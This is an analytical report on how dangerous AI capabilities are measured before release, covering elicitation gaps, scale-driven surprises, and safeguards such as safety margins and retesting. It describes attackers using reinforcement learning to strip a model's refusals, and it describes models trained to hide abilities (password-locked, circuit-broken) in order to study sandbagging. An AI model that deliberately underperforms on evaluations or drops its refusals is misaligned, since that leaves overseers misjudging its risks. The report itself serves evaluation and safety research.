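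Repeat tests help less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it after release. Before release, the red team would have to be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as anyone who might ever work on it, including people using methods that don't exist yet. Redwood doubts that a developer can build such a team.

OpenAI attempted a more limited version before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning tools and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusals to nearly zero. They also trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, one set of which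 involved finding errors they had planted in laboratory protocols.

The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four biology benchmarks and did worse than o3 on the other three and on hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

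This is a much more demanding test than measuring how often the released version refuses. But the result only covers attackers with a particular budget and 2025 methods, and anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can apply later methods to it. Wallace and colleagues also gave a reason for release that doesn't depend on the model lacking dangerous abilities. They expected it to add little danger because other open-weight models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. They hadn't fine-tuned those models in the same way, so they probably underestimated the models' abilities. That strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little danger, but it also means the existing danger was probably greater than the tests showed.

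The argument doesn't apply when the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own initiative, because testers then have nothing to match. Barnett and Thiergart say testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and that nobody currently knows how to show they have done so.

### Testing the methods on a known hidden ability

A well-funded red team will still miss an ability if its methods are bad at finding it. Researchers can test these methods by hiding an ability in a model and checking which methods recover it. Such checks are more important because models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

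Greenblatt and colleagues built "password-locked" models. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models without the password. They used the models' scores with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

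A single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and finding mistakes in code. Recovering it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password.

The method did much worse without good examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their full level, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. Human examples could hold a model back too. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, the research engineering tasks, checked their scores about eight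 times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to work like a person might do worse.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in finding mistakes, but worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. The locked model almost never got a problem right, so there were few correct answers to reward.

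These results are encouraging about fine-tuning, but the hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to find. In most cases, the researchers trained one copy of a model specially for the task, then trained the locked model, which started as another copy, to imitate its good answers. This may have made the skill easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. Small models that were locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The researchers also made no special effort to stop users from unlocking the models with a clever prompt.

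*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of recovering hidden abilities and added a harder kind of lock. This lock, called "circuit-breaking", trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted whenever it meets the locked material. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. It also reports that activation steering, which adds a fixed change to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

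Newer tests on the same two kinds of lock give a less clear ranking. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. The "base" version had only pre-training, while the "instruct" version was also trained by its developer to follow instructions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

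| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

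In the last method, which the researchers developed themselves, they adjusted only some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They chose the heads whose links to other heads weakened most when the model was hiding its ability.

Prompting easily beat ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, the opposite of what the earlier work suggested. The number of examples may explain part of this, since Niyigaba and colleagues mostly studied fine-tuning with very few. Results also varied a lot between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model had a standard deviation of about 17 points over five runs, so a single run could have badly misled a tester.

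No method worked best in all four columns. A tester who tried only noise would have seen almost no sign of the ability in the circuit-broken models, while one who wrote the start of the answer would have found that the base version got 61% right. The same method can also raise one model's score and lower another's. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told models to answer wrongly, then added five solved examples to the prompt. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 27% to 73% for Qwen3-32B but fell from 24% to 16% for Mistral-24B.

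Le and colleagues made steering work by measuring how a model's internal activity differed between its locked and unlocked states, then setting the activity to its unlocked value at a few chosen layers. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. The method failed on circuit-broken models. It also needs examples of the model's activity in the unlocked state. Researchers who have the password can get these easily, but a tester looking for a naturally hidden ability may have none.

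Their explanation was that steering had failed because it did not move the model's activity far enough. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until they had moved the activity about 60% of the way to its unlocked value, then rose steeply. A low score after steering can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the steering went only part of the way.

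If testers knew their methods' recovery rates, they could say how much a failure to find a skill should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. If their methods would find such a skill nine times in ten, failing to find it lowers the chance to about 4%. If their methods would find it only four times in ten, the chance is still about 20%.

The published experiments don't yet give those rates. They mostly report how much performance a method recovered from a few models, but a tester needs to know how often it would work across many kinds of hidden ability. The 3/n rule is too rough for small numbers, but by the exact formula, eleven successes in a row are compatible with a method that fails on 24% of similar models. Redwood adds that the researchers built all the locks themselves, so natural ones may work differently, and that nobody can check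 whether a method recovers an ability that no one has ever seen the model show. It thinks testing a few very different kinds of lock would largely answer the first objection. Circuit-breaking is one such kind, and a method that worked on all eleven password-locked models has already failed against it.

### Rare outputs and missing skills

A model may also fail a test because it can do the dangerous thing but hardly ever does. For example, it may know how to make a poison gas and refuse almost every time someone asks. Three different causes can produce 1,000 failures in a row:

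| Cause of the failures | Result of a million more attempts | Result of a better setup |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | No success | No success |
| The model has the skill but rarely shows it | Probably some successes | Possibly many successes |
| The setup prevents the model from using the skill | No success | Many successes |

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output on each use, 1,000 trials will miss it 99.9% of the time, but it will appear about 1,000 times in a billion uses. After 1,000 trials without the output, the testers' upper bound on its rate is 0.3%. That bound is accurate, but it allows for three million appearances in a billion uses, so it is too loose to be useful for a product of that size.

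Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such outputs from a small test. Instead of recording whether each query produced the bad output, they estimate the probability p that it would. Some queries are far riskier than others, and the riskiest ones dominate the danger. The researchers convert each probability to a score and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores:

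- Score = −log(−log p)
- log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

They forecast the score of the riskiest of n queries by setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score. The table shows an invented case in which the riskiest queries fall exactly on the line.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
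| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though the trend is alarming.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probabilities that Claude models assigned to one particular harmful text, which they could calculate without having the model write it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, they did so 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts underestimated the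 risk, which is the more dangerous error, only 34% of the time.

The researchers also ran a smaller and more realistic test, sampling whole answers and checking for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The keyword is only a rough measure of danger, because an answer can contain it and still be useless.

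The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send after release. Attackers who learn which requests work will send more of them, and the forecast doesn't account for that. The largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, while popular models receive billions, so a developer would have to extrapolate well beyond the range anyone has checked.

Replaying realistic conversations deals with part of the first problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running new models on real users' prompts before release. This predicted the GPT-5 series' post-release misbehaviour substantially better than existing tests, and it would have caught a new form of cheating in GPT-5.1. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such simulations lose precision when the behaviour is rare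 enough.

Testers can also make a rare output more common, then adjust for that when estimating its original probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by steering a model to create an unsafe version, sampling from that version, and giving each answer less weight the more the steering raised its probability. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance in the original and a one-in-100 chance in the unsafe version, 1,000 samples from the unsafe version will contain about ten examples. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of an example, so together they count as about one thousandth of an example in 1,000 samples, or one in a million.

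The unsafe version can also help distinguish a rare behaviour from a missing skill. If it gives working instructions in ten of 1,000 answers, and the steering supplied no new information, the original model almost certainly had the knowledge. If it gives none, the model may lack the knowledge, or the steering may not have gone far enough to reveal it.

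## Which source has produced more real surprises?

No test can prove that a skill is missing, so developers with limited time have to decide which kind of error to guard against first. Past surprises are the obvious guide, but people often retell them loosely. In a well-known example from 2024, a model scored 95% on a hacking benchmark after researchers improved the software around it, but the earlier score of 29% came from a different company's model.

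### Counting rules

These rules keep the count from favouring whichever stories are most famous:

1. Someone published a score or an expectation before the discovery, and a result on the same task after it.
2. If only the prompt, tools, scaffold or budget changed, the case belongs to elicitation. If only the model changed, it belongs to scale. If both changed, it is mixed, unless the record also has two scores for one model.
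3. One ability in one model, or in one step between models, is one case, however many benchmarks measured it.
4. A new model's result has to beat a forecast, a trend or a stated belief. An ordinary improvement isn't a surprise.
5. The discovery has to be something the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after its release. That was a surprise, but not an ability.
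6. A formal test missed the ability only if a developer or government body looked for it before release and reported it as absent or weaker than it was in the released model.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so "scale" here means a new model, whose improvement may come partly from better data or post-training. The fourth rule also makes it harder for scale cases to qualify, because few developers publish a forecast before they train a model, while any earlier test score can serve as the expectation in an elicitation case.

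| Case | Expected or measured first | Found later | Model changed? | Size | Missed by a formal pre-release test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting of a GPT-3 model, 2022 | 17.7% on arithmetic problems | 78.7% | No | 61 points | Predates such tests |
| GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, 2024 | 26 of 85 hacking tasks | 79 of 85 | No | 62 points | Unproven |
| Leading models' hacking time horizon, 2026 | 2 hours with AISI's usual token cap | 14 hours with a cap 20 times higher | No | Sevenfold | Partly, but AISI knew its cap was restrictive |
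| Word in Context, 2020–22 | GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected its design | PaLM, which also reads in one direction, beat guessing | Yes | From chance to clearly above it | Predates such tests |
| MMLU exam questions, 2021–23 | Forecasters' predictions | Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-4 all did better | Yes | Not stated | Not a dangerous ability |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking, 2026 | AISI's trend | Well above the trend | Yes | About 7 months of progress, by Epoch AI's index | Partly, because outsiders first tested a weaker checkpoint |
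| Zero Energy cyber range, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, and AISI expected the range to last | GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run | Yes | From 0% to 100% | No miss known |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, 2026 | Under 1% in March | 70.3% and 100% in November | Yes, and so did the setup | 70 to 99 points | Not a dangerous ability |

METR's work on GPT-4 agents is not in the table because its 8-point gain could have been due to chance. Google's Project Naptime raised scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, from 5% to 100% in one category and from 24% to 76% in another. It is also not in the table, because *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which describes these results, doesn't say whether the same model produced both scores in each pair.

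### Step-by-step prompting

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer and changed nothing else. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. Google's PaLM improved by about as much.

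The exact wording mattered less than the general idea. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) compared several phrases on the same model and found that "Let's think" alone raised the MultiArith score to 57.5%, about two-thirds of the 61-point gain from the best human-written phrase. An automated search then produced a longer prompt asking the model to work in steps "to be sure we have the right answer". This raised MultiArith to 82.0%, 3 points above the human-written phrase, and GSM8K to 43.0%.

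This is a clear case, because the model stayed the same and the method took almost no effort. But an informed tester would have been less surprised than the 61-point gain suggests, because Wei, Wang and colleagues had already shown that worked examples of reasoning could more than double large models' scores on GSM8K. Kojima found that the model didn't need the examples. The result also isn't direct evidence about the original GPT-3 of 2020, since OpenAI's fine-tuning may have made the later version more responsive to a bare instruction.

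### GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF

The hacking example is harder to interpret. InterCode-CTF has 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a practice site for high-school students. Google DeepMind had reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of the 81 tasks it tried, or 29%. Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade solved 81 of 85, or 95%, with an agent that mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the stronger o1-preview for planning. The models, the agent, the number of attempts and the set of tasks all differed between the two results.

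Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with the benchmark's original agent, which allows a fairer comparison. It solved 26 of 85 tasks with that agent and one attempt per task, and 79 with their own agent, five attempts per task, and GPT-4o also doing the planning. The gain for a single model is 62 percentage points. This is close to the 66 in the headline mostly by luck, because GPT-4o started from about the same score as Gemini 1.0.

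Some of the 62 points came from retrying. Ten attempts with the original agent raised GPT-4o's total from 26 tasks to 43, a gain of 20 points. The new agent added 42 points with only five attempts.

The original agent had serious flaws. It showed the model only its last five steps, cut each command's output to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. It often found the hidden text but reached the action limit before submitting it. The researchers restored the full history, allowed longer outputs and more actions, installed common hacking tools and had the model reason before each action. They also used an OpenAI feature that makes the model write its commands in a fixed format. Removing any one of these improvements lowered the total by at most eight tasks, so no single change explains the gain.

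The weak agent's scores also put the models in the wrong order. With that agent, OpenAI's older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks on one attempt, 14 more than GPT-4o. A tester who trusted those scores would have concluded that GPT-4o, the newer model, was worse at hacking.

The benchmark's answers may have been in the models' training data. The researchers became suspicious when an agent occasionally guessed the answer to a different task, so they asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Even if all nine came from memory and are among the 79 tasks GPT-4o solved, it still solved 70 of the other 76. The first score came from the same model, so memory would have helped there too. But the check can't detect whether a model remembers how to solve a task without remembering the answer, and the researchers say it didn't settle their doubts.

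Turtayev and colleagues say their results contradict earlier research suggesting that leading models can't do cybersecurity, and they cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o as an example. But they didn't rerun OpenAI's formal tests with their agent, so they haven't shown that those tests gave the wrong result. Skill at high-school puzzles might not have changed the release decision anyway.

### Zero Energy

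The best-documented case of a surprise from larger training runs is also the most recent. It involves Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building as AISI's hardest cyber range. In earlier ranges, AISI left a weak route for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one has stronger security controls and no such route.

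AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The fourth counting rule requires an expectation, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

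A change from 0% to 100% makes the improvement look more abrupt than it probably was, because only complete attacks count. The security company Irregular tested the same pair of models on many separate tasks and found large but less absolute gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
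| Attacks on real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Attacks on real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Complete attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |

Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Irregular doesn't give a forecast, so by the third and fourth rules these results support the Zero Energy case but don't count as a separate one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, so anyone who judged the next release by that one would have expected little improvement.

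The change of model is probably the main cause of the Zero Energy result, but other factors may explain some of the difference. AISI allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That is plausible, because in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, its earlier corporate range, models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. Sol is also part of OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so it may differ from Astra in product tier as well as generation.

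AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. If the mistake applied to all three models, it made the range easier but doesn't explain why only two solved it. Thesis9 adds that no security staff were watching the network, so the result doesn't show that the models could avoid detection.

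Even this example of scale depended on good elicitation. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have counted at least half of those successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so at least half of its successes would still have counted. AISI might then have credited the newer model with a jump that had mostly happened one release earlier.

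AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI gave the model its highest rating for hacking ability in a system card dated 17 November, and the public version had tighter safeguards. The forecast was wrong, but AISI's test measured the ability before customers had the model.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose faster in 2026 than scores on almost any other benchmark. When ARC Prize launched it in March, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. One natural reading is that the new model accounts for about 70 points and the adapted scaffold for the remaining 30.

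That calculation needs the March models' score with the adapted scaffold, which is missing. If they would have scored 1%, then 30 points of the rise appear only when a strong model is combined with a good scaffold, and can't be credited to either alone. If they would have scored 40%, the better setup would have raised their score by about 40 points, and the new model added another 60.

Two models from that period have scores with both kinds of scaffold, which give a rough idea of the missing figure. The GPT-6 Astra scores are for its highest reasoning effort.

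| | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The total rise from the top left to the bottom right is 85.3 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 49.4 points and the scaffold for 35.9. If the scaffold changes first, it accounts for 25.0 points and the model for 60.3. The new model therefore accounts for 58% to 71% of the rise. This split is approximate because the figures come from two separate sets of tests, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol cover only the public games.

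The 100% ceiling also distorts the subtraction, because a model that already scores 70.3% can't gain more than 29.7 points, however much the scaffold would have helped on harder games. And the scaffold's apparent contribution depends on the level of reasoning effort. At the "low" level, GPT-6 Astra gained 80 points from the better scaffold instead of 36, so results from that level alone would have made this look like an elicitation case.

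The standard score also depends on both problem-solving and how well a model works without its earlier reasoning. A new model can score higher by improving only at the second. The table counts that gain as a change of model, but it wouldn't help anyone who uses the model with its reasoning preserved.

### Why the public record is uneven

Far more people look for new abilities in a model after its release, and they may have years to find them, while a safety team may have only a few weeks. Anderljung and colleagues say that users have repeatedly found abilities that exceeded developers' expectations. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" to discover some of what it can do. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a more organised search by Palisade, which studied AI agents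 that entered hacking contests. In one contest, the agents succeeded half the time on tasks that took leading human experts about 1.3 hours.

All this searching makes elicitation surprises more likely to become public. A scale surprise happens inside a company, where a few people may see a model beat an internal forecast. Outsiders learn of it only if the company publishes both the forecast and the score. The Zero Energy case is in the table because a government body built the test and its chief executive admitted to being surprised.

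Companies' interests affect which elicitation cases become public. OpenAI had good reason to publish the scaffold changes that nearly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, since they made its model look better. A company that found it had underestimated a released model's ability to help make weapons would have much less reason to announce it, because it might worry about lawsuits, regulators, or telling attackers where to look. So failed safety tests are probably underrepresented in the public record compared with harmless elicitation gains. Some companies do disclose embarrassing facts, as Anthropic did about its testing of Mythos Preview.

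In the early cases, nobody had run a formal safety test for the ability in question, whether that was arithmetic on text-davinci-002, which Kojima's prompt drew out, or Word in Context. Neither case could therefore show that such a test had missed something. They show that people can badly misjudge what a model can do, but they provide little evidence about how often a careful test for a dangerous ability goes wrong.

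Academic papers create some surprises that come from neither source, because they often test models weaker than the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied work such as medicine, law and programming. They used Epoch AI's general index of ability to compare each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. A typical step between generations of the same model is about 12 points. In early 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common main subject of these papers.

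Someone who reads such a paper and then tries a current model may see a leap of a whole generation, but nothing unexpected has happened, because the paper was already out of date when it appeared. This mistake was easier to make because over half of the abstracts contained conclusions about AI in general instead of the specific model tested.

The 10.45-point gap is a rough estimate, because only 18% of the papers whose full text was available said when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Other assumptions about the date gave median gaps from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.5 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, so the true figure could be higher.

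Weak or unreported setups make it even harder to tell what caused a later improvement. Of the papers that tested a reasoning model, 21% reported whether its reasoning was switched on. Of those that tested a model able to use tools, only 6% reported whether it had access to them. If a paper reports a failure without these details and a newer model later succeeds, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the model rather than the setup.

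Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the effect of weak setups with a chain of nine downgrades that lowers a software engineering score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The chain has the same weakness as the headline result from InterCode-CTF. The downgrade labelled "scaffold", for instance, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also estimated six of the nine steps from related results instead of measuring them, and they say the chain is only an illustration.

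They also write that METR has shown that elicitation matters much more than model version. If they mean METR's GPT-4 experiment, the claim is too strong, because even the largest gain from elicitation there only matched the gain from changing models.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference in the age of the models tested between papers concluding that AI can't do something and papers concluding that it can. Old models are common throughout the literature, so a negative result isn't wrong just because a newer model existed.

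### Verdicts on number, size and missed tests

The two sources are nearly tied by number, with four scale cases, three elicitation cases and one mixed case in the table. The count depends heavily on the rules. Every strong new model would count as a surprise without the fourth rule, and elicitation would be far ahead without the third, because each new prompt or scaffold that raised a score would count separately. The cases also aren't a random sample, since they are the ones with good records. Scale surprises are probably more undercounted than elicitation surprises, because so few forecasts are public. Thesis9 reports that AISI has raised its forecasts several times this year, which suggests there were more scale surprises than the two hacking cases in the table.

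Percentage points are a poor way to compare the size of these surprises, because they depend on how hard the tasks are and how close the model already is to 100%. For hacking, months of progress are a better measure. The sevenfold gain from AISI's larger token budget is 2.8 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the rate AISI estimated in February, or about 8 months at the faster rate it found with the larger budget. The figure for Mythos Preview is about 7 months. The two trends measure different things and both estimates are uncertain, so these numbers don't show that one source produces larger surprises than the other.

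They do show that a tight token cap can hide as much ability as one of the biggest recent jumps between models added. A new model can easily raise scores more than a switch between two sound scaffolds, as GPT-6 Astra did on Irregular's tests. But fixing a bad setup can raise scores as much as a new model does, or more.

None of the eight cases shows a developer releasing a model with too little protection because a formal test had missed a dangerous ability, but three come close. AISI's tests understated what leading models could do under its usual token cap, but AISI knew this and measured the error itself. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o may have underestimated its hacking ability, but the record includes no rerun with a better agent. The released version of Mythos Preview completed an industrial range that an earlier checkpoint had failed. This is the clearest miss of the three, and it came from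 further changes to the model after the test, not from better prompts or tools.

There is good reason to expect that tests miss abilities mostly because of poor elicitation, since a new model's abilities can be measured before release. Two of the three near misses fit that expectation. But three cases are very few, and a miss is hard to document. Someone has to get the same version of the model, repeat the original test with better methods, and publish both scores. Outsiders often can't do this, because companies withdraw old models and keep many of their test tasks private.

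## Which safeguards does each source call for before release?

There is too little public evidence to justify guarding only against new abilities from larger training runs or only against abilities the tests missed, and the two problems call for largely different precautions. Developers need early warning and time to prepare for what their next training run might produce, and better tests to find abilities they may have underestimated in their current model.

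### Matching safeguards to failures

A developer can use a forecast to decide when to start building safeguards, though the forecast can't stop a larger run from producing a new ability. Testing checkpoints during training, and again before staff start using the model, shows whether the forecast was right. The tests have to cover many abilities because a run may improve one that nobody was watching. Increasing the size of runs in smaller steps limits how far a single run can overshoot the forecast.

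A developer could do all of this and still release M from the first worked case after measuring a score of 10%, when better tools would have raised it to 35%. To avoid that, the developer needs to test with several scaffolds, large token budgets, and versions of the model fine-tuned not to refuse. It also needs outside testers who will try methods its own staff haven't thought of.

| Safeguard | Use against a jump in the next run | Use against an elicitation gap |
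|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from smaller runs | Give time to prepare | Little, unless they include gains from new methods |
| Tests during training and before internal use | Reveal the ability early | None if the setup is weak |
| Smaller steps between runs | Limit the overshoot | None |
| Better scaffolds, larger budgets, fine-tuned test versions | Measure the new model properly | Draw out hidden ability |
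| Repeat tests when methods improve | None for a model that doesn't exist yet | Reveal later gains |
| Outside testers | Check the timing and the forecast | Try methods the developer missed |
| Safety margin | Allows for growth until the next test | Allows for methods invented after the test |
| Safeguards built in advance | Avoid a long delay | Avoid a long delay |

The last three serve both purposes. Strong elicitation nearly does too, because a developer can't tell how much a new model has improved if the scaffold hides half the improvement. A developer with little time would do best to use its strongest elicitation methods on every new version before staff use it widely.

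Outside testers also need the right version of the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports that it gave them early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. That reduces the risk that they test a different version from the one released, the mismatch that caused the dispute over o1.

### A score of 12% and a threshold of 30%

In a hypothetical case using the same hacking benchmark and its 30% threshold, M scores 12% before release. Better methods add 20 points over the following year, and the next model, M′, trained with ten times as much compute, gains 22 points over M. The two gains add up in this example, though real ones often don't.

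| Model and setup | Score | Safeguard that catches the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| M, original test | 12% | No crossing |
| M, better methods | 32% | Stronger elicitation before release, or a margin of at least 18 points |
| M′, original test | 34% | A test of M′ before staff use it |
| M′, better methods | 54% | The same test of M′ |

A perfect forecast for M′ would not show that M can reach 32%. If the better methods already exist when the developer tests M, a thorough team can find that score before release. If someone invents them six months later, the developer has to rely on its margin or a repeat test.

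Smaller increases in compute help with M′. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, a run with 3.2 times M's compute would score 23%, and the full tenfold run would score 34%. From the 23% score, the developer would learn that the ability was growing quickly and would still have time to act. If the ability appears all at once, the intermediate run might score 12%, and the developer would have no warning.

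If both gains are halved, M scores 22% with better methods and M′ scores 23% in the original test, so neither source crosses the threshold alone. But M′ scores 33% with the better methods, which is above the threshold. The developer could retest M with the better methods, test M′ on time with the old setup, and find both scores below the threshold. Only a test of M′ with the better methods, or a margin of at least 7 points, would catch this crossing.

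### What a larger margin costs

With a margin of m points, the developer treats a model as having reached the threshold once it scores 30 − m. The developer would need a margin of 18 points to flag M, which would also flag many harmless models.

Imagine 90 models with scores spread evenly between 0 and 30%, or three models per percentage point. After release, better methods add 5 points to 60% of them, 10 points to 30% and 20 points to the remaining 10%, whatever their starting score. These shares are invented, but they roughly match the gains in the scaffold comparisons. For margins of up to 30 points:

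- Models flagged = 3m
- Crossings caught = 3 × [0.6 × min(5, m) + 0.3 × min(10, m) + 0.1 × min(20, m)]

In total, 24 of the 90 models eventually cross the threshold.

| Margin | Models flagged | Crossings caught | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 points | 15 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 points | 30 | 21 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 points | 60 | 24 | 0 | 36 |

Widening the margin from 10 points to 20 catches three more crossings and adds 27 false alarms, or nine for each extra catch. After a false alarm, the developer builds safeguards, delays a release or restricts access for a model that would have stayed below the threshold. It may be reasonable to accept nine false alarms to catch one model that could help make a biological weapon, but that is harder to justify for a less harmful ability.

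Better elicitation reduces the number of false alarms needed to avoid missing a crossing. If stronger methods drew out half of every later gain before release, twelve of the 24 models would score 30% or more in the test, and a 10-point margin would flag the other twelve. False alarms would fall from 36 to 18, with no crossings missed.

This margin covers only later improvements in method. A developer that tests on a schedule, rather than testing every new version before anyone uses it, also needs room for the next training run, because abilities can triple in six months at METR's estimated rate. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in compute and for tests at every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else that could go wrong.

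### What Anthropic's policy used to require, and what it requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a separate trigger for each source of surprise. The company had to run a full round of tests on a new or existing model if either of two things had happened since the last round:

1. Its performance on automated tests in dangerous subjects had improved as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would improve it. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more arithmetic.
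2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The second trigger was based on calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the gains directly. A model could therefore need a full retest even if its parameters hadn't changed.

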